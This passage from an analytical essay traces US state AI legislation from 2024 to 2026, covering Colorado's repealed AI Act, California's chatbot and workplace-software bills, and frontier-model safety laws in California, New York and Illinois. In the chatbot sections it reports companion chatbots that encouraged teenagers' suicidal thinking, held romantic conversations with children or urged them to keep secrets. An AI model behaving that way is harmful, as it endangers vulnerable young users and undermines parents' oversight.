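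In August 2025, Polis called legislators back to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and added the AI law to the agenda. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted four AI bills and more than 150 lobbyists. By the evening of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats thought they had a deal, but it collapsed on Monday. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) explains that the deal would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, so a software company might have had to pay for a decision its customer made.

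Rodriguez said that businesses, unions and consumer groups had agreed, but that "big tech" had refused because of the liability. His account understates other businesses' opposition. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision harmful, and The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that business and technology leaders together ended the deal. Still, companies that build AI and companies that buy it have conflicting interests in how liability is shared, so he was probably partly right.

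When no deal was reached, Rodriguez changed the bill so that it only delayed the law to 30 June 2026. Polis, technology leaders and the attorney general had all hoped for more time. Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The Senate passed the delay 32–2, and Polis signed it on 28 August.

Business Law Today argued that this was not a victory for the technology industry because the law was still in place, which was fair at the time. Opponents can stop a bill if legislators fail to agree, but once it passes, they need a majority to change it. Opponents of Colorado's law had twice failed to find one.

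### The repeal, and where the law stands now

Polis then set up a work group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. It included business and consumer representatives, and its meetings were not fully public. In March 2026 it published a draft that dropped most of the 2024 law. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, the US Justice Department joined the challenge, and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement.

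Legislators introduced the work group's draft as SB 26-189 on 1 May, with one significant change. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Testing | Impact assessments and annual reviews by deployers | None |
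| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required |
| Notice to the person affected | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a human if feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review on request |
| Chance to fix a violation | A legal defence for companies that follow a recognized risk framework and correct violations | 60 days' notice before the state can sue, where a fix is possible, until 2030 |

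The new law does not create a private right of action, but it settles how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. The August deal had failed over this issue.

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement without much enthusiasm. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he blamed technology companies' spending for the loss of his original law and said the new one had been "whittled down to no testing". He also pointed to the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules. When Polis signed the replacement, Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps ahead of his time. Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell, a Republican, told CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* that the 2024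 law had driven some technology businesses out of the state. If so, they left in anticipation of the law's duties, which had not yet taken effect.

Colorado's replacement law took effect when Polis signed it, 47 days before the old duties were due to start, but its own duties begin on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A law firm's summary in May said xAI's lawsuit could delay that date (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In October the lawsuit was still under way and enforcement was still suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

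As of early December 2026, Colorado has a disclosure law that companies must follow from January, unless the courts or legislators postpone it again. Business groups are also contesting the detailed rules that the attorney general has been writing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged start dates. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Jordan Crenshaw had registered to lobby against the original bill on 7 May 2024, the day before it passed.

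### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Connecticut's SB 2 was the bill most similar to the Colorado law. It passed the state Senate in April 2024 with support from IBM and Microsoft, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, said he would veto it, and the House never voted on it (EPIC, *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation*, 2024). Maroney returned in 2025 with a bill that he narrowed as it advanced. The Senate passed it by a large majority, but Lamont objected again and the House again let it die. Connecticut enacted an AI law, the CART Act, in 2026. Some of its duties took effect in October, including one that requires employers announcing large layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, a much lighter duty than testing software for bias.

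Virginia's HB 2094 had the same basic design as Colorado's law, with reasonable care, impact assessments and enforcement by the attorney general, but it defined high-risk systems more narrowly. Democrats controlled both chambers by a seat or two and passed the bill in February 2025. Technology trade groups asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto it, and he did in March. He said it would reduce jobs and investment in the state, and that existing laws already protected consumers from discrimination. Democrats were far short of the two-thirds majority they needed to override him.

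In Texas, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024, with duties of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. Technology companies and free-market conservatives attacked it, and in March 2025 he introduced a replacement, HB 149, which dropped the duty of care and the assessments for private companies. Instead, it banned a few uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or deliberately discriminating, and established that a system's unequal effects were not enough to prove intent to discriminate. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on schedule in January 2026.

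| Bill | Scope | Burden | Main opponents | Who was paying attention | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Broad | Substantial | Business groups, some unions | About 90 lobbying clients, local press | Signed, delayed, then repealed |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Broad | Substantial | Governor, business groups | Mainly lobbyists and the policy press | Died in the House after a veto threat |
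| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Broad | Lighter than in 2024 | Governor, business groups | Mainly lobbyists and the policy press | Died in the House |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Broad | Substantial | Technology trade groups | Mainly lobbyists and the policy press | Vetoed |
| Texas HB 1709 | Broad | Substantial | Technology companies, free-market groups | Lobbyists, policy press, conservative think tanks | Replaced by HB 149 |
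| Texas HB 149 | Broad | Light for most companies | Little organized opposition | Similar to HB 1709 | Signed and in force |

The attention column is the least certain, because nobody has counted the general press stories that ran on these bills before the decisive votes. But none of the bills became a national story as SB 1047 did.

### Did low attention let a costly bill through?

Bills with substantial burdens drew little public notice in these four states, but only Colorado's became law with its main duties intact. Low public attention therefore does not seem to be enough to get such a bill enacted.

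The comparison between Colorado and Connecticut is especially useful because their legislatures considered very similar bills in the same weeks. Both states had Democratic majorities and a business-friendly Democratic governor. Public attention was low in both, so it can't explain why Colorado's bill passed and Connecticut's failed. The obvious difference is that Governor Lamont of Connecticut threatened a veto before the House voted, while Governor Polis's office in Colorado said only that it would monitor the bill.

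Polis might have made the same threat if he had had more time. The Colorado bill reached his desk five weeks after its introduction, and by then a veto would have meant publicly rejecting the work of his own party's majority leader. Speed may have helped Rodriguez by limiting how much pressure companies could build, although dozens of them had noticed the bill and registered lobbyists within two weeks.

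Culpepper's work suggests that more public attention could have saved the law if voters had sided with job applicants and tenants against software companies. We can't test that with these cases, because none of the four bills attracted that kind of attention.

### Does the opposition come back?

A second claim about quiet bills is that the opposition they avoid before passage returns before enforcement. Colorado fits this fairly well, except that Rodriguez outvoted the opposition rather than avoiding it. Companies that had failed to get a veto in 2024 then had almost two years to fight the law, and each new start date gave them another deadline to lobby against.

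Other laws suggest that opponents don't always win when they fight a law again after it passes. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms went through a much louder fight before it passed and is still in force, and the 2024 law treated insurers who followed the 2021 law as compliant. Rodriguez also worked on the state's data privacy law, which he said took three years, including a year in which the attorney general's office settled the rules. Texas's HB 149 took effect on schedule, though it requires so little that companies have little reason to keep fighting it. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of an early fight from that of a lighter burden.

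Federal pressure also complicates the Colorado case. Companies failed to change the law in two sessions of 2025 but succeeded in 2026, after President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws and his Justice Department joined the xAI lawsuit. The work group published its draft before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have been the whole cause. But it must have made waiting for 30 June look riskier to the law's supporters.

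### Was it just badly drafted?

Many people who dealt with the law thought the real problem was its text. The Colorado Technology Association complained that consumers would not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. Even the sponsor expected the law to need fixes, telling the committee in April 2024 that legislators would have another year to resolve any remaining conflicts. A bill that had spent two sessions in committee would probably have had clearer definitions.

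Other people found the law fairly ordinary. A privacy lawyer told IAPP that "nothing in this law is really substantially different" from other broad AI frameworks around the world. Workday, which sells hiring software and would have had to comply, congratulated Polis on signing it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the bill originated in model legislation written by an HR technology company, and called its enforcement very weak.

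The negotiations also suggest that drafting was a secondary problem. When the two sides met in August 2025 to repair the text, they failed mainly because they could not agree on who would be liable for discrimination, which better wording could not settle. The 2026 replacement removed the duty of care and the assessments rather than clarifying them. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, objected that legislators had taken out important safety and testing requirements.

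Haste also does not seem to have been business groups' main objection. SB 26-189 went from introduction to final passage in eleven days, less than half the time its predecessor took. The president of the Colorado Chamber praised the result because she had helped negotiate it. Consumer advocates had also taken part in the negotiations, and the ACLU of Colorado testified in favour (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Most of the bargaining took place in a committee that few voters knew existed. This closely resembles the quiet politics that Culpepper found in Dutch takeover rules, although Colorado's consumer groups had seats on the committee.

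Poor drafting made the law easier to attack and gave Polis a respectable reason to reopen it. The burden the law placed on companies better explains why they kept opposing it even after legislators offered to fix the text.

Supporters did win some protections. If the law takes effect on time in January, Coloradans rejected for a job or a loan partly because of an algorithm should be able to get an explanation, correct the data and ask for a human review. Virginia has no comparable law. Passing the stronger bill first may have helped, because business groups then needed a deal to get rid of it. But a work group might have reached the same compromise in 2024, when Polis's office first asked for one.

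### From wide-ranging bills to targeted ones

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that state lawmakers had backed away from broad AI regulation and were returning with "more targeted" bills. It attributes the change to governors who vetoed or derailed the earlier bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry. That explanation fits Lamont and Youngkin well, and Polis reasonably well.

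The report is a journalist's summary and does not count bills by scope, but it is consistent with what Brennen found about bills on algorithmic discrimination. Legislators were still interested in AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Many of the new bills dealt with chatbots that talk to children or with employers' use of AI, which voters can understand without knowing what a high-risk system is.

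## What happens when a bill is narrow but closely watched?

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed two bills, one on children's chatbots and one on software that manages workers. In September 2026 he signed a successor to each. The same legislature passed all four bills, so comparing each veto with the later signature leaves fewer possible explanations than comparing California with Colorado. The remaining ones are public attention, changes to the text, the groups behind each bill and the approaching end of Newsom's time as governor.

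### Two chatbot bills on one desk

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. California's definition includes apps marketed as friends or romantic partners. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not what its maker intended.

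California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services if they mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

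AB 1064 was much stricter. According to *SB 1119* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the later bill, AB 1064 would have kept children off any companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with them. Chatbots generate replies from statistical patterns, so a developer can make harmful replies rare but would struggle to show that one was unforeseeable. The safest way to comply might have been to exclude everyone under 18.

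Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) announced that he had signed SB 243 on 13 October, the day he vetoed AB 1064. In the veto message he called the interactions that AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent", but said its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that her bill would still have allowed educational tools for children.

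Both bills had plenty of attention by then. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family's lawsuit was in the news by the end of August. Journalists had also obtained internal Meta documents that reportedly described its chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* credits these stories with drawing attention to SB 243. The governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had also called regulation "essential" at an event for child safety bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

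Newsom decided on two chatbot bills on the same day, amid much the same coverage. He signed SB 243, which imposed the lighter burden, and vetoed AB 1064, which imposed the heavier one. Since both bills had drawn similar attention, the different outcomes suggest that the difference in burden mattered more. But the two decisions were not independent. In his veto message, Newsom cited SB 243 as proof that he had acted, and he might have found AB 1064 harder to veto if it had been the only chatbot bill on his desk.

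### From the veto to SB 1119

Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119. Legislators had named it Adam's Law after Raine.

More cases had come to light in the meantime. *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists lawsuits from November 2025 over the deaths of a 17-year-old in Georgia and a 23-year-old in Texas, both of whom had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots that had groomed children or urged them to keep secrets from their parents. The committee also cites a report that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, so many parents had a personal reason to follow the subject.

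Attention probably rose after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, but nobody has published comparable counts of coverage for the two autumns. The increase may have been smaller than it looks, since Raine's death, the best-known case, was already public by then.

The prospect of a popular vote changed the bargaining more visibly. Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on children's use of AI, which would let Californians pass a law without the legislature or the governor. OpenAI proposed a competing measure. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that the two organizations agreed on a single measure in January 2026, months after OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. Other child safety groups attacked the deal. Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes", and an open letter in March objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations.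 Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework as the starting point for SB 1119.

SB 1119's history resembles the Swiss campaign on executive pay, where the threat of a public vote weakened business's usual advantage. But in this case OpenAI, the best-known company in the industry, joined the drafting before voters could decide, so the bill began with ideas the company had already accepted.

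Companies had also changed their products. Character.AI, which runs one of the most popular companion apps, had announced a ban on users under 18. Meta and OpenAI had introduced parental controls, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August, two weeks before the final vote. These changes reduced what the bill would cost companies. The firm in the earlier calculation fights only bills that would cost it more than $10 million. If a bill requires $40 million worth of changes, but lawsuits and bad publicity have already pushed the firm to make $35 million worth of them, the law adds only $5 million and the firm doesn't fight it. Public attention can therefore weaken opposition to a bill even if it doesn't change any legislator's mind.

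A company that has already paid for safety features also gains if the law makes its competitors pay for them. OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on 31 August, the day the Assembly passed it. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026) gave as one reason that the company's new product for teenagers already reflected the same approach.

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but their tone was mild. They began their April letter by saying they appreciated the bill's general approach, and asked legislators to see how SB 243 worked first. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal centre at the University of San Diego, was also listed as an opponent in April, but by July it was offering to support the bill if legislators made it stricter.

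### More duties, but a lower standard

SB 1119 is longer than AB 1064 and in some ways more demanding. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that allow children must assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it and submit to independent audits. By default, children can use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, though parents can adjust these limits, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

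However, SB 1119 is easier to satisfy on the point that led to the 2025 veto. It requires reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies, whereas AB 1064 would have required a chatbot that could not foreseeably produce them. A company can comply with SB 1119 and keep its teenage users, but under AB 1064 it might have lost them all, which could have cost it far more than an annual audit.

Legislators softened the bill further in its last weeks. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records amendments on 17 and 28 August.

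| | Version before the Assembly committee in July | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When families can sue | Any violation that causes a child actual harm | Harm from violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings or harmful replies |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm, if the accounts are linked | For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line |

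Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the week of the last amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the changes. Child safety groups also got some of what they wanted. Several had asked for rules against simulated intimacy, and *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists romantic roleplay among the outputs that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent.

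The right to sue was therefore narrower than SB 1119's supporters first proposed, and SB 243 already included one. That right still makes SB 1119 a heavier law than most AI laws Newsom signed in 2024. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May, and the Assembly then passed it 64–4. On the earlier grid, it fits among the heavy bills with high public salience.

### Why did Newsom sign it?

The changed text is the most obvious explanation. Newsom had named one defect in AB 1064, and the legislators who wrote SB 1119 met with interested groups for months to write a bill without it. He had also publicly committed to signing something.

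This explanation looks incomplete given another bill Newsom signed the same day. AB 1709 requires social media companies to stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to users under 16, or to keep those users off their platforms. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, calls it perhaps the most controversial of the 13 child safety bills signed that day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it thought the bill would in effect ban under-16s from social media. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because it might in effect ban minors from chatbots. These decisions could be consistent, since he thinks teenagers need to learn to use AI and may not think they need infinite scroll. But he seems to have become more willing to restrict what technology companies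 offer children, regardless of SB 1119's exact text.

Public concern could explain that, but so could Newsom's expected run for president in 2028. In 2025 he could veto a bill and promise a better one, but he leaves office in January 2027, so by September 2026 he had no further session to keep such a promise. Vetoing a bill named after a dead teenager would also have given a rival candidate an easy attack ad. Arnold thought politicians feared traceable decisions like this one, whereas few voters could have traced a veto of SB 1047 to anything that had happened to them.

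The most likely explanation is that the effect of attention was mostly indirect. It made inaction risky for OpenAI as well as for Newsom, so OpenAI stopped opposing regulation and started negotiating over it. We can't separate the effect of attention from that of drafting, because we don't know whether Newsom would have signed SB 1119's text in 2025 or AB 1064's text in 2026.

The law may also change before it has much effect. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, when California will have a new governor, and opponents can use the delay to seek changes, as opponents of Colorado's law did.

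### The No Robo Bosses Act, twice

The second pair of bills concerns automated decision systems, software that scores or ranks workers or recommends decisions about them. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored them. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 and signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026.

| | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
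| Decisions covered | Employment decisions, including hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Discipline and dismissal |
| Notice | Before and after use, to workers and job applicants | To the worker, after a decision based primarily on the software |
| Human involvement | No sole reliance on software for adverse decisions, and human review | No sole reliance on software, and a human must corroborate a decision based primarily on it |
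| Senate vote | 28–9 | 28–10 |
| Assembly vote | 45–17 | 53–14 |

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer for low output. Under SB 947, a manager must check the recommendation against other relevant information, such as whether a conveyor belt broke down that week, before approving it. If the warehouse then fires the packer, it must say that it used the software and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. SB 7 would also have required the warehouse to tell people, including job applicants, about such software in advance.

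Newsom objected to those notices in particular. According to HR Dive, he said SB 7 would impose "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using "the most innocuous tools", while failing to address misuse directly. SB 947 addresses both complaints. It drops the advance notices and targets a specific misuse by forbidding employers to use software to predict and punish workers' exercise of their legal rights. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes a broader ban in an earlier version, covering systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. Tobey and colleagues found only the narrower rule about legal rights in the bill that passed.

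These changes did not satisfy business groups. The Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947 and complained of "overly broad definitions", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The California Farm Bureau objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill regulated low-risk uses of the software. Newsom signed the bill over the Chamber's objections and without the support of a prominent convert like OpenAI.

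Unions supported both bills, so their support alone cannot explain why one failed and the other became law. It does help explain why there was a second bill. Workers as a group face the problem Olson described, but a union federation already has members, dues and lobbyists, and can return the next year with a bill that addresses the objections in the veto message. Children have no such organization, and the parents who campaigned for SB 1119 became involved because of individual tragedies.

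A surge of public attention is harder to find behind SB 947. No single case of a worker fired by software became as well known as Raine's death. Worry about AI and jobs may have grown more generally, and Newsom signed several other laws on the subject that month. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, SB 951, requires employers to disclose when AI is a main cause of a mass layoff, and that the Chamber opposed that bill too. Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) describes another, which stops the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI.

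Newsom also seemed to be addressing an audience outside California. On the day he signed the worker bills, executives of leading AI companies were in Washington to endorse President Trump's plan for the industry to regulate itself. "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House," Newsom said in his announcement, reproduced in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). A Democrat preparing to run for president has good reason to want both that contrast and union support. This motive is plausible, but as with his veto of SB 1047, there is no direct evidence for it.

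### What the two pairs have in common

| What changed between veto and signature | Children and chatbots | Software that manages workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public attention | Already high, probably rose | Lower, and any rise is hard to show |
| Text | Answered the veto message | Answered the veto message |
| Main opponents | OpenAI switched sides, trade groups stayed critical | Chamber of Commerce still opposed |
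| Organized support | New coalition around three legislators | Same union sponsor |
| Governor | In his last session | In his last session |

The only clear changes in both pairs were that legislators rewrote the bill to meet Newsom's stated objection and that Newsom was closer to leaving office. A vetoed bill therefore probably didn't need a marked rise in public attention to succeed on its second attempt, though a bill as demanding as SB 1119 may have needed one.

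The text and the timing changed together in both pairs, so comparing the bills cannot separate the two effects. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 and received again unchanged in 2026 would help, but neither pair includes one. The vetoes also reveal little about legislators, who passed all four bills. The computing threshold in SB 1047 suggests that Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones.

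### Chatbot laws in other states

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. It requires companies to estimate users' ages for any conversational AI service open to the public, so it covers more products than California's law. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died by suicide in 2023 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots, and her family had sued the company. Also in 2026, legislators removed the testing requirements from the state's broad law on algorithmic discrimination. The state, governor and year were the same in both cases, and the law with a narrower subject and an identifiable victim did better. Industry opposition to the two may have differed too, so this is only rough support for the idea that attention helped.

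New York legislators passed a chatbot bill, S 9051, that builds on the language of AB 1064, and some Californian child safety groups wanted SB 1119 to copy parts of it. The stricter approach can evidently pass a second legislature, but AB 1064 also passed California's legislature and failed only when it reached the governor.

Most chatbot bills still fail, as Brennen's count showed, and companies have found ways to limit the ones that advance. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products, as the earlier analysis would predict for a bill too popular to kill. If the exemptions get through, a chatbot law named after a child could fail to cover the chatbots that most children in the state use.

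## How did frontier AI laws get enacted after the 2024 veto?

Three states enacted laws on frontier models in the two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Each law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had proposed and then dropped.

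### The report Newsom commissioned

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. The group, which included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of the bill, published its report in June 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the report stressed transparency and supported whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations, in which outside experts test a model's performance and look for weaknesses.

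*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that these recommendations mostly matched what Newsom had just vetoed. The big exception was liability, which the experts barely discussed. Wiener could now base a bill on proposals that the governor's own advisers had approved, provided he left out liability provisions.

### California's SB 53

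Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing service for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37–0, according to *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, which Bennett (2025) wrote for an Assembly committee. In July, a few weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added requirements for safety plans and public reports on new models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he took the experts' report as a go-ahead.

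The summer version of SB 53 also required outside audits from 2030. Shortly before the final votes, legislators removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a clause requiring the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk. That clause would have partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. He signed the bill without it, which is further evidence that the complaint was not his main reason for the veto.

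Under the final text, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. According to BillTrack50, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse the bill, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed either a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

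SB 53 drew much less attention than SB 1047. Transformer reported that companies still pushed back, but mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper columns. They complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says this lobbying weakened the bill.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes for the bill in the Assembly, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). It had passed SB 1047 by 30–9. The far lighter bill won no more votes in the Senate, though some seats had changed hands in between. Since the legislature had also passed the heavier bill, the lighter text mattered mainly for getting the governor's approval.

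### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025, before Wiener had rewritten SB 53. Its lead sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat who later ran for Congress. Earlier versions resembled SB 1047 in that they used the same computing and cost thresholds and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too high a risk.

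They also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a capable and inexpensive Chinese model released that January. But distillation is the only technique named, and a developer might build an equally dangerous small model in some other way.

Hochul then negotiated for six months. OpenAI pressed her to bring the bill closer to California's, and trade groups representing Google, Meta and Amazon opposed it. Anthropic's policy chief had criticized the bill in June, though Terms.Law lists the company as a later backer. The resulting chapter amendment, S.8828, replaced most of what legislators had passed.

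The amended law uses SB 53's thresholds. It leaves out distillation, the ban on releasing risky models, and the original bill's whistleblower protection. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was also dropped during these talks, amid heavy influence from industry. The incident-reporting rule stayed stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

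The RAISE Act is a good example of quiet politics in Culpepper's sense. Legislators voted in public for a demanding bill, and then the governor's office and a few well-informed groups decided what it would require. A New Yorker who followed the June vote would have had to read a second bill, months later, to learn how much had changed.

### Illinois adds an audit

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or destroyed over $1 billion of property. To qualify, a developer only had to publish a safety plan and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill's text (Illinois General Assembly) also let developers meet the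 safety-plan requirement through a federal agreement or EU rules, much as OpenAI had asked Newsom to allow.

Anthropic opposed OpenAI's bill, SB 3444, and supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators with AI liability bills, called the approach in SB 3444 "pretty indefensible". Other experts also expected the bill to fail.

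Legislators instead took up SB 315, which had been in the Senate since January 2025. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. The Republican leaders of both chambers became co-sponsors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI had all asked for amendments. The amendments delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, specified who could carry out an audit and made clear that the bill created no civil liability.

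The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have experience with experts on frontier model safety. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the documents stay on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

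John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had complained that an early draft would have let his next-door neighbour do the audit. Later amendments addressed that complaint, but TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors had no national standards to apply. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said audits would divert scarce money to lawyers. That argument is weak for now, because the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The group replied that successful AI companies will soon reach that figure.

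SB 315 moved too fast to attract much public attention. People in AI policy and reporters interested in the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic followed it closely, but there is no sign of a campaign aimed at ordinary Illinois voters.

### California's audit laws of 2026

California returned to audits the following September with two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale describes the pair as a state-recognized auditing framework that includes "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI systems. Connecticut and Virginia had already enacted laws of this kind. OpenAI endorsed both California bills on 9 September, according to the news site Forkast.

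It is less clear what AB 1405 and SB 813 require of frontier developers. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors, so it affects developers mainly through the auditors they hire. Forkast writes that SB 813 mandates independent risk assessments. WilmerHale more cautiously advises companies that outside assessments "may become" a more important part of compliance, which suggests that not every frontier developer already has to get one. It is safer to read the two laws as helping to create a supply of trustworthy auditors, and Illinois law as still imposing the clearest duty to use one.

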